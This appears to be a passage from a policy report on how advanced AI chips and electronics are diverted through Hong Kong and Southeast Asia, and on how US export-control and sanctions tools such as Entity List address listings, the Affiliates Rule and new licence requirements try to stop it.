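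The parties could name a Hong Kong recipient because the chips were already in Vietnam, out of the American seller's sight, and the declaration went to Vietnamese customs officers, who do not enforce US licence requirements. A Hong Kong address would have stopped a sale in California. Elb was the declared recipient on a re-export, and nothing in the records suggests that it was the declared buyer when the chips were first sold.

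Even on this last leg, shipments do not have to pass through Hong Kong. In February and March 2025 a Malaysian logistics firm sent two consignments straight to a company in Chengdu, in western China. The papers for one described the goods as a "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that does not exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's range for gamers and the H100 is made for data centres. AEOW/INPACT suspects deliberate mislabelling. It traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total. The routes and years overlap with those of C4ADS's 50, so some shipments may be in both counts and the two totals cannot safely be added.

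### Licences for five more countries

Most of these schemes depended on declaring a destination that needed no licence. On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to five such destinations: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS considers that all five present an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026).

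Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian data centre now generally needs a US licence to sell its accelerators to a broker in Malaysia. Previously, there was a clear offence only if the broker sent the chips on towards Hong Kong or the mainland, or if somebody knew that he would. The change should make cases easier to prove, because prosecutors would no longer have to show where the chips ended up.

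It would also have required a BIS official to review most of the schemes in the table. An exporter sending Lui's 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur today would have to apply for a licence and name the end user, and BIS could ask the supposed customer to confirm the order. The same applies to ALX's deliveries to Singapore and Malaysia and the servers English ordered for Thailand. A false certificate might still succeed, but the government as well as a salesperson would have to accept it.

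The rule does less to stop front companies in the United States. Hao Global's purchases from Lenovo were domestic sales, and the later shipments allegedly left for Canada under a false description. Canada is not one of the five countries, and a smuggler who labels accelerators as adapters would not apply for a licence anyway. BIS also exempts sales in the five countries to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, though the exporter must report them. Janford and Hao Global were both American companies on paper, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how carefully exporters check who is behind a buyer that claims the exemption.

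India and Vietnam, the other two countries on C4ADS's routes, are not among the five, although the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Some smugglers will probably look for a new declared destination, as they did when Hong Kong stopped being useful as one.

Hong Kong is unlikely to win that business back. Malaysia has lost its main advantage over the city, since exports to both now need a licence, but BIS reviews applications for Hong Kong under its policies for China, while an application for a real data centre in Malaysia has a better chance. The rule also leaves Hong Kong's existing part in the trade largely unchanged. Fortune Global's alleged role was to pay a company in Texas, and a new licence requirement for Thailand or Malaysia affects such a payment only if it also stops the shipment being paid for.

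The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as mainly a way to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get round the hardware restrictions. Under the earlier rules, as Epoch AI read them, renting accelerators abroad was generally lawful. Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving those customers.

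The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) expects this to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Those that lose access there will have more reason to want accelerators in China. Some may be able to buy H200s legally, since President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell that model to China. For anything more powerful, the alternatives are Chinese-made chips or smuggled ones, and a mainland company that buys smuggled chips will need somebody abroad to pay for them in dollars.

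## How often Hong Kong appears on US lists

Between late February and early September 2026, the United States sanctioned more than 60 companies with Hong Kong addresses over trade with Iran, The Wire China found. In the same period, BIS added no companies from Hong Kong or anywhere else to its Entity List. How large Hong Kong's role appears therefore depends on which list is used.

### The best available counts

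The Entity List has no separate total for Hong Kong because the Bureau of Industry and Security has filed the city's companies under China since December 2020. The nearest figure is for China as a whole. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), an annual review by a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the data company WireScreen that the list covered roughly 1,300 Chinese companies and individuals in autumn 2025. Kharon put the whole list at more than 3,400 entities in September 2025. If WireScreen counted Hong Kong as part of China, as CNAS does, the two together made up about 38 per cent of the list, but Hong Kong's own share is unknown. The list has also grown quickly, from close to 1,300 companies across all countries in May 2020, according to The Wire China (2020).

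For the Treasury's SDN List there are several partial counts of Hong Kong companies, nearly all connected with Iran.

| Hong Kong listings | Period | Total they belong to |
|---|---|---|
| 31 companies in the Triliance oil network | January 2020 to March 2023 | One network |
| At least 95 entities, over Iranian oil and sanctions evasion | 2020 to May 2026 | About 8,000 SDN additions in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025 alone |
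| 17 companies, over Iranian "shadow banking" | July 2025 | 22 entities in what appears to be the same round |
| More than 60 companies, over trade with Iran | February to September 2026 | All Chinese companies sanctioned over Iran; total not given |

The figure of 95 comes from *Oil, Arms, and Cash*, as summarised in Chinascope's *China Is Using Hong Kong Entities to Facilitate Iran’s Sanctions Evasion*. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation published the report on 11 May 2026 and took the number from a public list. It is at most about 1 per cent of the names the Treasury added over the period, based on CNAS's yearly totals.

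Many of the 95 have little to do with chips. The Triliance companies and the 17 from July 2025 would account for 48 of them, or about half, if the foundation counted them all. Triliance sold Iranian oil, and the July round concerned the proceeds of such sales, as Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iran's "Shadow Banking" Network of Illicit Oil Traders* (2025) explains.

The 95 and the 60 cannot be added together. Companies sanctioned between February and May 2026 may be in both counts, and The Wire China included electronic component sellers that the foundation may have left out.

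### From a list to a number

To count the Hong Kong companies on the Entity List, a researcher has to search the addresses under China for "Hong Kong" and for districts such as Kowloon, because some addresses omit the city's name. The researcher must then merge duplicates, set aside entries that list only an address, and read the notices published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to learn why it listed each company. CNAS has made this easier by releasing its data on additions from 2017 to 2025, with addresses copied from official notices. A full search would also cover BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744—Unverified List* (2025), which names buyers the agency could not verify, including some in Hong Kong.

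The Treasury's list also labels countries inconsistently. OFAC's entry for HK Hesin Industry, a company formed in December 2025 and sanctioned by July 2026, gives the country as "Hong Kong" for its registration number but "China" for its Kowloon address. A search by country might find it under either label.

One company can also look like several. *Woke Trading Hongkong Limited*, a page in OpenSanctions' database of combined sanctions lists, shows eight addresses for one company, and at least four are versions of 1 Wang Kwong Road. Counting addresses would therefore overstate the number of both companies and places.

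Until the end of 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a company with addresses in both Hong Kong and the mainland twice, once under each. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2014) made 19 entries for 16 persons, partly because two persons in China also had Hong Kong addresses. CNAS counts such a pair as one in its report but keeps both in its data. A researcher who counts rows in that data will therefore get higher figures for the earlier years and could mistake the change of method for a fall in listings. The number of entries can still exceed the number of entities when a company has addresses in two countries. In March 2023, BIS added 37 entities under 38 entries (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023).

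Some listed companies are hard to assign to either Hong Kong or the mainland. The Treasury sanctioned Sweet Ocean Industrial, an electronics company with a Hong Kong address, in August 2026 for allegedly helping an Iranian university obtain laser technology. The Wire China found that its only director, Tian Jianbai, also owned half of Shenzhen Sweet Ocean Technology, which had three employees. Sweet Ocean Industrial is listed under Hong Kong, but it may have operated mainly from Shenzhen. A mainland manufacturer's entry can also include the address of a Hong Kong branch that had no part in the offence. CNAS counts a company on the SDN List under every country where it has an address, so the national shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

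Other countries pose the same difficulty. When BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, it put three of the seven under Malaysia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* that Malaysia's trade ministry recognised only two of the three. The third, PT Megaspeed International, has the "PT" prefix used by Indonesian companies.

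Even an accurate count of Hong Kong companies on US lists will include many that never handled a chip. The Standard's *US sanctions HK registered shipping firms over Iran oil transport* describes a round of sanctions that included five Hong Kong shipping companies, alongside tankers that had carried millions of barrels of Iranian crude. Some "Hong Kong-related" names had nothing to do with trade. CNAS notes that in 2025 the Treasury sanctioned six government officials in the city under the 2020 executive order on Hong Kong's autonomy. The emergency declared in that order has since expired, and OFAC's *Hong Kong-related Designations Updates and Removals* (2026) announced that the agency was removing people sanctioned under the order from the SDN List. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports 48 such removals in July 2026, so a chart of Hong Kong names on the list would show a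 drop that month even if no front company had left it.

The largest errors in counting Hong Kong's entries on US lists come from using the wrong database. OpenSanctions' *Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* listed 2,655 entities connected with the city in August 2026, but these come from many governments' lists and include 455 political office-holders, such as members of the city's legislature. Comparing that figure with the Entity List's total of 3,400 would wrongly suggest that Hong Kong accounts for 78 per cent of the list.

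### Rounds that concern chips and other electronics

The table below leaves out rounds that concerned only oil or shipping. The 2024 rounds come from Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Sanctions Hong Kong, Iran Companies for Supplying Iran Military* (2024), FDD's *Treasury Sanctions Highlight Hong Kong’s Role as Emerging Sanctions Evasion Hub* (2024) and The Diplomat's *More Chinese Companies Sanctioned by the US Over Russia Trade* (2024). The later rounds come from Kharon, The Wire China and The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

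| Date | List | Targets | Hong Kong's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SDN | Suppliers to Iran's missile and drone programmes | Four companies, one of them a seller of Iranian commodities |
| July 2024 | SDN | 12 people and companies, over missile and drone parts for Iran | Shared with Iran and mainland China |
| August 2024 | Entity List | 42 Chinese and Hong Kong companies, over goods for Russia | Not separated |
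| September 2025 | Entity List | 32 companies and institutes, 23 of them Chinese | Not separated |
| August 2026 | SDN | Almost 60 companies, ships and people, over Iran | At least about seven of the 22 Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Entity List | Seven companies linked to Megaspeed, over AI chips | None |

Another round of listings, in December 2024, targeted China's own technology industry. BIS listed Chinese companies and restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI systems. Fortune (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to impair China's ability to use technologies that threaten US security. BIS might list a Hong Kong company in a round like this for its part in Chinese chipmaking, without alleging that it was a front.

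The August 2024 round was large but covered only a small part of the trade. Bickett's sample for December 2023 alone contained 206 Hong Kong companies. Even if all 42 companies that BIS listed in the August round had been in that sample, they would have made up only a fifth of it. Most of the suppliers in StateWatch's later sample were not under sanctions either.

Many of the 42 were small distributors with a few employees, and some sold online. The Diplomat argues that such companies can easily supply the wrong customer by accident, and that BIS pays more attention to where the goods went than to what the seller intended. A listed company is therefore not necessarily a front, since a small distributor may itself have been deceived by a buyer much like Example Trading Limited.

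### A rate for Hong Kong, and the trouble with comparisons

Hong Kong had 1,609,720 local companies at the end of June 2026. If 60 companies with Hong Kong addresses went onto the SDN List between February and September, the rate was:

60 ÷ 1,609,720 × 100,000 = 3.7 per 100,000 companies

That is one company in about 26,800. The share should be a little higher, since the count was "more than 60", but it could also be lower, because some of the 60 may be mainland companies with an address in the city, which the register of local companies does not include. Either way, a supplier that knows only that its customer is a Hong Kong company knows almost nothing about whether the customer is, or will soon be, under sanctions.

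A similar rate for the United Arab Emirates would be difficult to calculate because its free zones keep separate registers, but shares of individual rounds are easier to find. Hong Kong accounted for 17 of the 22 entities in the July 2025 shadow-banking round, leaving at most five for the UAE and Turkey, where the network also had front companies. However, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN (2025), lists the UAE ahead of Hong Kong and Singapore among the places where Iranian shadow banking is most prominent. According to Chinascope, FinCEN estimated that Hong Kong had $4.8 billion of such transactions in 2024. Hong Kong may have had more listings in July because Iran's bankers divided their business there among more companies, each handling less money.

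For goods, the comparison depends on the year. In the September 2025 Entity List round, 23 of the 32 additions (72 per cent) were Chinese, and the other nine were from Turkey, the UAE, India, Taiwan and Singapore. But CNAS reports that the five companies the Trump administration listed in 2025 for breaking controls on Russia were in Turkey, the UAE and India. None was in Hong Kong, although BIS had listed 42 Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia on a single day in 2024. Kharon adds that one mainland chipmaker, which BIS listed mainly for other reasons, had also supplied Russian military users.

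From November 2025 to late November 2026, BIS listed three companies under Singapore, three under Malaysia and none under Hong Kong. Hong Kong therefore had zero listings per dollar of chip trade, which makes Singapore and Malaysia look riskier regardless of how much chip trade they have. This comparison is misleading because the Treasury kept sanctioning companies in Hong Kong throughout that period. The zero reflects BIS's decisions and is not evidence that front companies had left.

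### What a listing count measures

BIS can list a company without proof of a crime. Its rule on Megaspeed cites "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and Bot Mutiny notes that the rule includes no claim that any diversion took place. The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

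The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) sometimes reverses its listings. In November 2025 it removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, part of a large American distributor's group, together with six aliases that it had listed under Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong). It cited new information about how these businesses were related and their promises to improve export compliance. Before the removal, counting each alias as a company would have overstated Hong Kong's total by six.

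The count also depends on where investigators look. A dozen companies on US lists give addresses at the East Sun Industrial Center in eastern Kowloon, according to The Wire China. Since 2023 the Treasury has sanctioned seven of them, and the Commerce Department has listed the other five. About a third of the 22 Chinese companies sanctioned in August 2026 shared a Hong Kong address with an earlier target. This pattern is partly real, because front companies do cluster at the offices of secretarial firms. But an investigator who finds one front in a building has good reason to check the other companies there, while fronts in buildings that nobody has examined are not counted.

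The lists still have some value as evidence despite both problems. The Treasury and BIS have access to intelligence, bank records and seized goods that outside researchers lack, and both have listed Hong Kong companies over many years and under different presidents. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 12* (2025), written for Congress, calls the city an "export controls and sanctions evasion hub" for Russia, Iran and North Korea. The listings support that description, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking Hong Kong against Dubai or Istanbul, or for judging whether its illicit trade grew between two years.

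### The trade truce and the Entity List

BIS was already adding fewer names to the Entity List before the United States and China agreed a trade truce in late October 2025. CNAS counts 523 additions in 2024 and 183 in 2025, including 40 in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The September 2025 round was the first since March. Part of the fall was a return to normal after the large rounds that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since the first Trump administration had added only about 110 names a year between 2017 and 2019.

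BIS stopped adding names to the Entity List after the truce. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS had added names every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, but none in the eight months to 26 June 2026. The gap lasted about thirteen months, until the Megaspeed listings of 23 November. At the 2018–2024 pace, BIS would have added names about eleven times in that period.

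For Chinese companies, there is direct evidence that the truce was responsible for the gap. The timing alone would not prove it, because the gap also covered Turkey and the UAE, which were not parties to the truce. In June, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026), that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. They included the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, and an interagency committee had already approved them for listing. According to one source, some of the companies had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. The report does not specify how many of the 100 were in Hong Kong. If even a few were, the Entity List omits Hong Kong companies that US officials had already decided belonged on it.

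The Treasury continued to add names to its SDN List, with 1,764 additions in 2025 by CNAS's count, down from 3,135 in 2024. The decline came largely from fewer listings over Russia, while Iran-related listings rose above the level of any year since at least 2017. By the spring of 2026, the Treasury had sanctioned more than 1,000 people, companies, ships and aircraft in its Iran campaign, which began in February 2025. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned companies in Hong Kong, the UAE and Oman on 11 May 2026, just before a US-China summit.

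One explanation for the difference is that Beijing cares less about a small Hong Kong trader than about DeepSeek. The United States was also at war with Iran from February 2026, while it was trying to negotiate peace between Russia and Ukraine. It was therefore much more likely in 2026 to sanction a Hong Kong company supplying Iran than one sending similar chips to Russia.

An SDN listing is the heavier penalty, so the Treasury's sanctions partly make up for the pause at BIS. They help less with Russia, where both agencies became less active. Koren and Spicher argue that a list without new names loses value as buyers move to new intermediaries. They cite Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name repeatedly, so BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at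 BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that he did not understand why the agency had stopped using such an "important and powerful tool" when it could have worked alongside the Treasury's sanctions.

The Megaspeed listings do not show that BIS has resumed its old pace. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and BIS acted only after the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the company was not yet on the list. BIS listed none of the seven companies under China.

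## Listing addresses instead of company names

When BIS puts a Hong Kong company on the Entity List, the owner can form another within days, often with the same secretarial firm and at the same address. In June 2024 BIS began to list addresses too, without company names. The licence requirement for a listed address covers every company that uses it, including any formed after the listing.

### What the rule covers

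The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it lists addresses in *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024). It wrote that shell companies are easy to dissolve and re-form because they have no employees, fixed premises or reputation worth keeping, but that they depend on service providers for an address. BIS had often listed shell companies located at these providers' offices. It chose not to name the providers because a secretarial firm's name does not appear on export paperwork and the seller may never learn it.

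The regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows it to list an address "in limited circumstances", such as when several companies on the Entity List use the address or when BIS does not know the name of a company there. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* also allows it to act when the people who control an address obstruct an end-use check, in which US officials try to find out what happened to exported goods. BIS does not have to show that every tenant has done something wrong.

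Each address entry so far requires a licence for goods on the Commerce Control List and for EAR99 goods in a supplement to the Russia and Iran rules. The supplement lists goods by customs code and includes the codes for ordinary chips. For many companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists by name, sellers need a licence for everything subject to the EAR. If a tenant of a listed address also has its own, stricter entry, BIS's *Address Screening* (2024) tells sellers to follow that entry.

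The licence requirement applies when a company using the address is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, but not when it only pays for the goods. A secretary who only files the buyer's forms does not trigger it either. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The agency estimated that the change would bring no additional licence applications, presumably because it expected sellers to turn the orders down.

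If Example Trading Limited used a listed address, the distributor in Texas would need a licence to sell it microcontrollers even if the story about kitchen appliances were true. The distributor would only have to check the address, without working out whether the company was lying.

### How a lawful tenant can get relief

Suppose Example Lighting, an invented maker of household lamps, uses the same room and buys the same microcontrollers. Its supplier can apply for a licence, naming Example Lighting and stating that the address is on the Entity List, but the application would have to overcome the presumption of denial.

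Example Lighting cannot ask BIS to remove the address from the list, because the regulation gives that right to the owner or operator of the address. BIS may agree if the address no longer presents a high risk, for example because the operator has begun to screen its clients effectively or teach them about export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), the End-User Review Committee has 30 days to review a request, but BIS examines it first and may take longer. The licence requirement stays in force until a notice of removal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare.

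Moving is much simpler. The licence requirement applies to the address, so Example Lighting can avoid it by using a different one, but unfortunately Example Trading can too.

BIS knew that the rule would affect innocent companies, and it acknowledged in the regulation that an address may pose a risk for reasons outside the control of some of the companies there. A company there that sells furniture or holds a family's flat loses nothing directly, but a small electronics company may lose its American suppliers because of an unrelated company at the same address.

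### Eighteen addresses in four rounds

| In force from | Hong Kong addresses added | Hong Kong total | Trade behind the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 01 to 08 | 8 | Russia |
| 27 August 2024 | 09 to 11 | 11 | Russia |
| 1 November 2024 | 12 to 15 | 15 | Russia |
| 8 October 2025 | 16 to 18 | 18 | Iran |

BIS published the first eight addresses in full, and five of them are in Mong Kok. Two are rooms in the Ho King Commercial Center, and two more are overlapping sets of rooms on one floor of Hollywood Plaza.

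The August round added three addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey, as the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2024) announces Addresses 09 and 10 in the same paragraph as the Turkish address, and Address 11 several paragraphs later. BIS treated Address 11 separately because it had links to companies on the SDN List or to companies that had failed an end-use check. The round's 42 Chinese entries, which some reports describe as 42 companies, were 39 named parties and the three Hong Kong addresses. The named parties included Piraclinos, Chipgoo, and two of the Bonham Strand companies, Kvantek and Superchip.

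The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added the next four addresses in November and listed them under China, as usual. The Wisconsin Project places the four in Hong Kong and counts eighteen addresses there in total, including five in the Ho King building.

The latest three addresses appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which ties them to Emily Liu's procurement network for Iran. Two are Rooms 1605 and 1605A of the Ho King building. The third is in Hung Shui Kiu, a town in north-west Hong Kong, far from the office districts. The Megaspeed round, the first after the long pause in listings, included no Hong Kong address, so the total has stayed at eighteen for more than a year.

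### What happened at the listed rooms

Kharon counted more than 1,400 entities at the sixteen addresses listed in 2024, an average of about 88 per address. At that rate, the three Hong Kong addresses in the August round would cover about 260 entities, compared with the 39 parties that BIS named under China. Listing addresses therefore reaches many more companies, though BIS has examined few of them individually. Even so, 1,400 is less than one in a thousand of Hong Kong's registered companies.

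In February 2025 the Treasury sanctioned six companies in Hong Kong and mainland China for helping an Iranian network buy drone parts. Kharon found that two of them, DDC Develop Industry and Dingtai Industrial, had used addresses already on BIS's list. DDC shared its address, a single room, with more than 130 other entities.

BIS had listed both addresses because of goods going to Russia, so finding Iranian fronts there supports its view that some addresses serve several illicit networks. It is less clear whether the listings hindered the two companies. Kharon does not say when they bought the goods, and they may have done so before BIS acted or from suppliers who did not check the address. By the time of Kharon's report, both companies had registered elsewhere in Hong Kong, at addresses linked to fronts that the Treasury had sanctioned a year earlier for supplying the same Iranian network.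 A supplier would not have found the new addresses on BIS's list, but might have noticed the links by comparing them with the addresses of sanctioned companies.

The best test of the rule would compare what tenants of a listed address bought before and after the listing, but no such figures appear to be public. In 2024 a US official reported that shipments to Russia had fallen, but the rule cannot have caused that fall, which came before BIS listed the first addresses. Any later fall that year would be hard to attribute to the rule alone, because the banks were refusing Russian payments at the same time.

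### Screening clients or moving office

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted secretarial firms to turn away suspicious clients. In its press release, BIS said the rule "requires enhanced client screening", but the rule itself contains no such duty. BIS's *Guidance for Non-U.S. Corporate Service Providers* (2024) recommends that firms check clients against US lists and do further research in some cases. It also advises them to take extra care with clients who trade with countries such as Russia and Iran, or to limit dealings with those clients. A firm that becomes involved in a violation may face penalties even if it is not a party to the sale.

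The threat of a listing gives some firms a much stronger reason to screen clients than Hong Kong's own small penalties do, because a listing could drive away every client that buys American electronics. The threat matters less to a firm whose clients mostly hold property or family investments. The rule therefore sensibly puts the most pressure on firms that serve traders.

A secretarial firm can still move out after its address is listed, as Tenyan did, or before, as Jinzhong did. BIS listed Room 1605 sixteen months after it listed Office 4 on the same floor. The next tenants of the listed rooms will be subject to the licence requirement even if they have had nothing to do with Iran.

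Moving does take effort. The firm has to find new premises, and clients that used its address have to change their records and tell their banks and suppliers. Moves can also be traced. The Wisconsin Project identified the new rooms of both Tenyan and Jinzhong, and it suggests that BIS list new addresses as such firms move, if they continue to serve illicit buyers. BIS would still have to keep tracking the firms, but each new entry would cover all the clients that had moved with the firm.

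The proposal is reasonable if BIS can act within weeks. At its recent speed, it would mostly list rooms the firms had already left. BIS can act faster by notifying a particular exporter that sales to an address need a licence. It may do so orally if written notice follows within two working days. Other exporters, however, would not know about the requirement.

### Exporters' complaints

Companies complained about the rule within a week. At a BIS advisory committee meeting on 18 June 2024, an industry official said their company did not always collect an address at the point of sale. Mark Renfeld, an export compliance manager at Hewlett Packard, said some compliance officers relied on names to find a match and would now have to check every order by hand until they had new software. He asked whether the problem was temporary or worth the expense. Hillary Hess of BIS replied that it was "hard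 to tell", but that shell companies had been a problem since she arrived 36 years earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* reports the exchange.

Comparing addresses is harder than it sounds, particularly in Hong Kong. BIS's first eight entries spell the street outside the Ho King building both "Fa Yuen" and "Fayuen". A program that looks for an exact match to one spelling will miss the other.

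Two months after the meeting, BIS published guidance on such cases. A seller should treat "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" as the same place, and should assume a match if it cannot confidently rule one out. Another company at a listed company's address is a warning sign that the seller must investigate, even if BIS has not listed the address itself.

The guidance deals with part of the complaint, but not the work of screening. A distributor that sells to a few hundred regular customers can check them against only eighteen Hong Kong addresses in an afternoon, but a large online seller has to check every new order, however short the list is.

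BIS also expects sellers to check names that are not on any public list. Earlier in 2024 it had privately sent American companies a list of nearly 700 risky foreign suppliers. At least 29 of those suppliers were among the companies it added to the Entity List that August, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Over 100 to Entity List*.

A more basic weakness is that a distributor normally sees only the address its customer provides. Example Trading could keep its registered office in a listed room and give the distributor a warehouse address in another district. The distributor would have to look the company up in the Hong Kong register to find the listed address.

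### The Affiliates Rule

A company that moves usually keeps the same owner, and in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to identify restricted companies by ownership instead of address. Until then, an Entity List entry covered the listed company and its branches but not its separate subsidiaries. BIS explained that listed companies could create new subsidiaries to deceive suppliers, and that it then had to find and list them one at a time.

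The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. If one listed company owns 35 per cent of a business and another owns 15 per cent, the restrictions apply to that business and to any company in which it holds at least half. Where the owners' restrictions differ, the strictest apply. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users and by some parties on the SDN List.

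A seller can break this rule by honest mistake, because liability is strict. If it knows that a listed party owns part of its customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception that fits. BIS expected the extension of the Entity List to add about 170 licence applications a year. Researching customers who turn out not to require a licence would probably be the larger burden.

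The suspension that began on 10 November 2025, after the trade truce with China, now runs to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice for extending it. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. Even during the suspension, a subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent is probably violating the EAR.

The cases from Hong Kong show how much depends on who holds the shares:

| Company | Connection with a listed party | Would the rule catch it? |
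|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a listed mainland manufacturer | The manufacturer holds at least half | Yes |
| ETS International | Its director had co-owned Arttronix, but a third person held the shares | No |
| Sigma Technology, before BIS listed it | Its owners also controlled the listed Sinno Electronics | Only if listed parties held at least half |
| Micro Device, before the Treasury sanctioned it | Emily Liu's brother-in-law formed it | Only if Liu or another covered party held at least half |
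| Subsidiary of an unnamed company at a listed address | Its parent uses the address | No |

BIS deliberately excluded companies located elsewhere whose parent is registered at a listed address. It reasoned that such a company may not be risky just because its parent has registered at a secretarial firm's office. The exclusion protects many ordinary companies, but it also allows a front to keep its holding company at a listed address and buy chips through a subsidiary at an unlisted one.

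The Affiliates Rule is therefore best suited to corporate groups that own their subsidiaries openly, and is weak against a person who owns one company after another. Kharon describes a case that began in July 2021, when BIS listed Info Rank Technology of Hong Kong, Beijing E-Science and one of E-Science's managers, but not the companies' owner, Minxian Kong. A week later, Kong founded Microblox Technology in Beijing, at the same address as E-Science. Because Kong was not listed and owned all of Microblox, the rule would not cover it on the basis of ownership. Kharon considers Microblox a diversion risk but does not show that it has diverted anything.

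Listing more individuals, as Bickett recommends, would make the rule more useful, because each listing would extend to the companies the person openly controls. But owners can transfer their shares. Kharon found that a listed British businessman transferred a company to two people close to him two days after BIS announced the rule. The filings do not show why, and he had denied knowing about the procurement scheme for which BIS listed him. In Hong Kong, a nominee can also hide the true owner from the start. A distributor that could not see the owner's name would still be liable if the owner was on a US list.

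### Stronger measures

Unlike the address rule, sanctions on the secretarial firms themselves would still apply after a firm moved office, and they would fall on the business that took the fee rather than on its neighbours. But they would disrupt lawful clients, and an owner could easily carry on through another firm, as Zhong Weifang did when Jinzhong took over Vfon's office. The Treasury could sanction such an owner personally if it had evidence that he knew what his clients were doing. Firms that kept serving a network after US authorities had publicly identified it would be better candidates for sanctions.

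Banks are harder for a front company to replace. Since December 2023 the Treasury has had the power to sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. After Treasury warnings in 2024, Hong Kong's largest banks refused Russian payments, which is better evidence that pressure on banks works than anyone has produced for the address rule. But sanctioning one of those banks would block dollar payments for a vast number of lawful customers and could disturb markets well beyond the city. The threat is more credible against a small bank with a poor record, and front companies are likely to turn to such banks once the large ones reject them.

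A money-laundering designation could cover all of Hong Kong. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets the Treasury designate a country, bank or class of transactions as a "primary money laundering concern". It can then order American banks to keep extra records, identify the people behind payments, or close the accounts that foreign banks use to pay in dollars. The case for using Section 311 is that Hong Kong's front companies have many different names, addresses and owners but often need dollars. FinCEN's findings on Iranian shadow banking in the city would help justify the designation.

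The power can do great damage, however. When the Treasury proposed in 2005 to cut off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, over its North Korean business, depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Closing dollar accounts for all of Hong Kong, whose currency is tied to the dollar, could cause a financial crisis. Washington would also find it hard to explain why it had chosen Hong Kong when FinCEN ranks the United Arab Emirates ahead of it for Iranian shadow banking. An order to keep records on a narrow class of transactions, such as payments for electronics by newly formed Hong Kong companies, would be much easier to defend. It would help investigators find the payer, whom the export rules largely do not cover.

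Since June 2023, European Union sanctions law has allowed member states to ban exports of specified sensitive goods to a country that presents a particularly high risk of diversion to Russia. If they banned exports of certain chips to Hong Kong, no buyer there could lawfully receive those chips from an EU seller, so the ban would not depend on identifying front companies. The EU designed the measure as a last resort, and member states must agree to it unanimously.

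Such a ban would disrupt a huge lawful trade to stop a small illicit one if it covered all ordinary chips. A ban limited to a short list of components that Ukrainian investigators repeatedly find in Russian weapons would do less harm. But many of the European-brand chips that reach Russia come from factories outside Europe, and EU law does not directly bind independent distributors there. A front company could also move its orders to Shenzhen unless the ban covered mainland China, and European governments would find a ban that broad far harder to accept.
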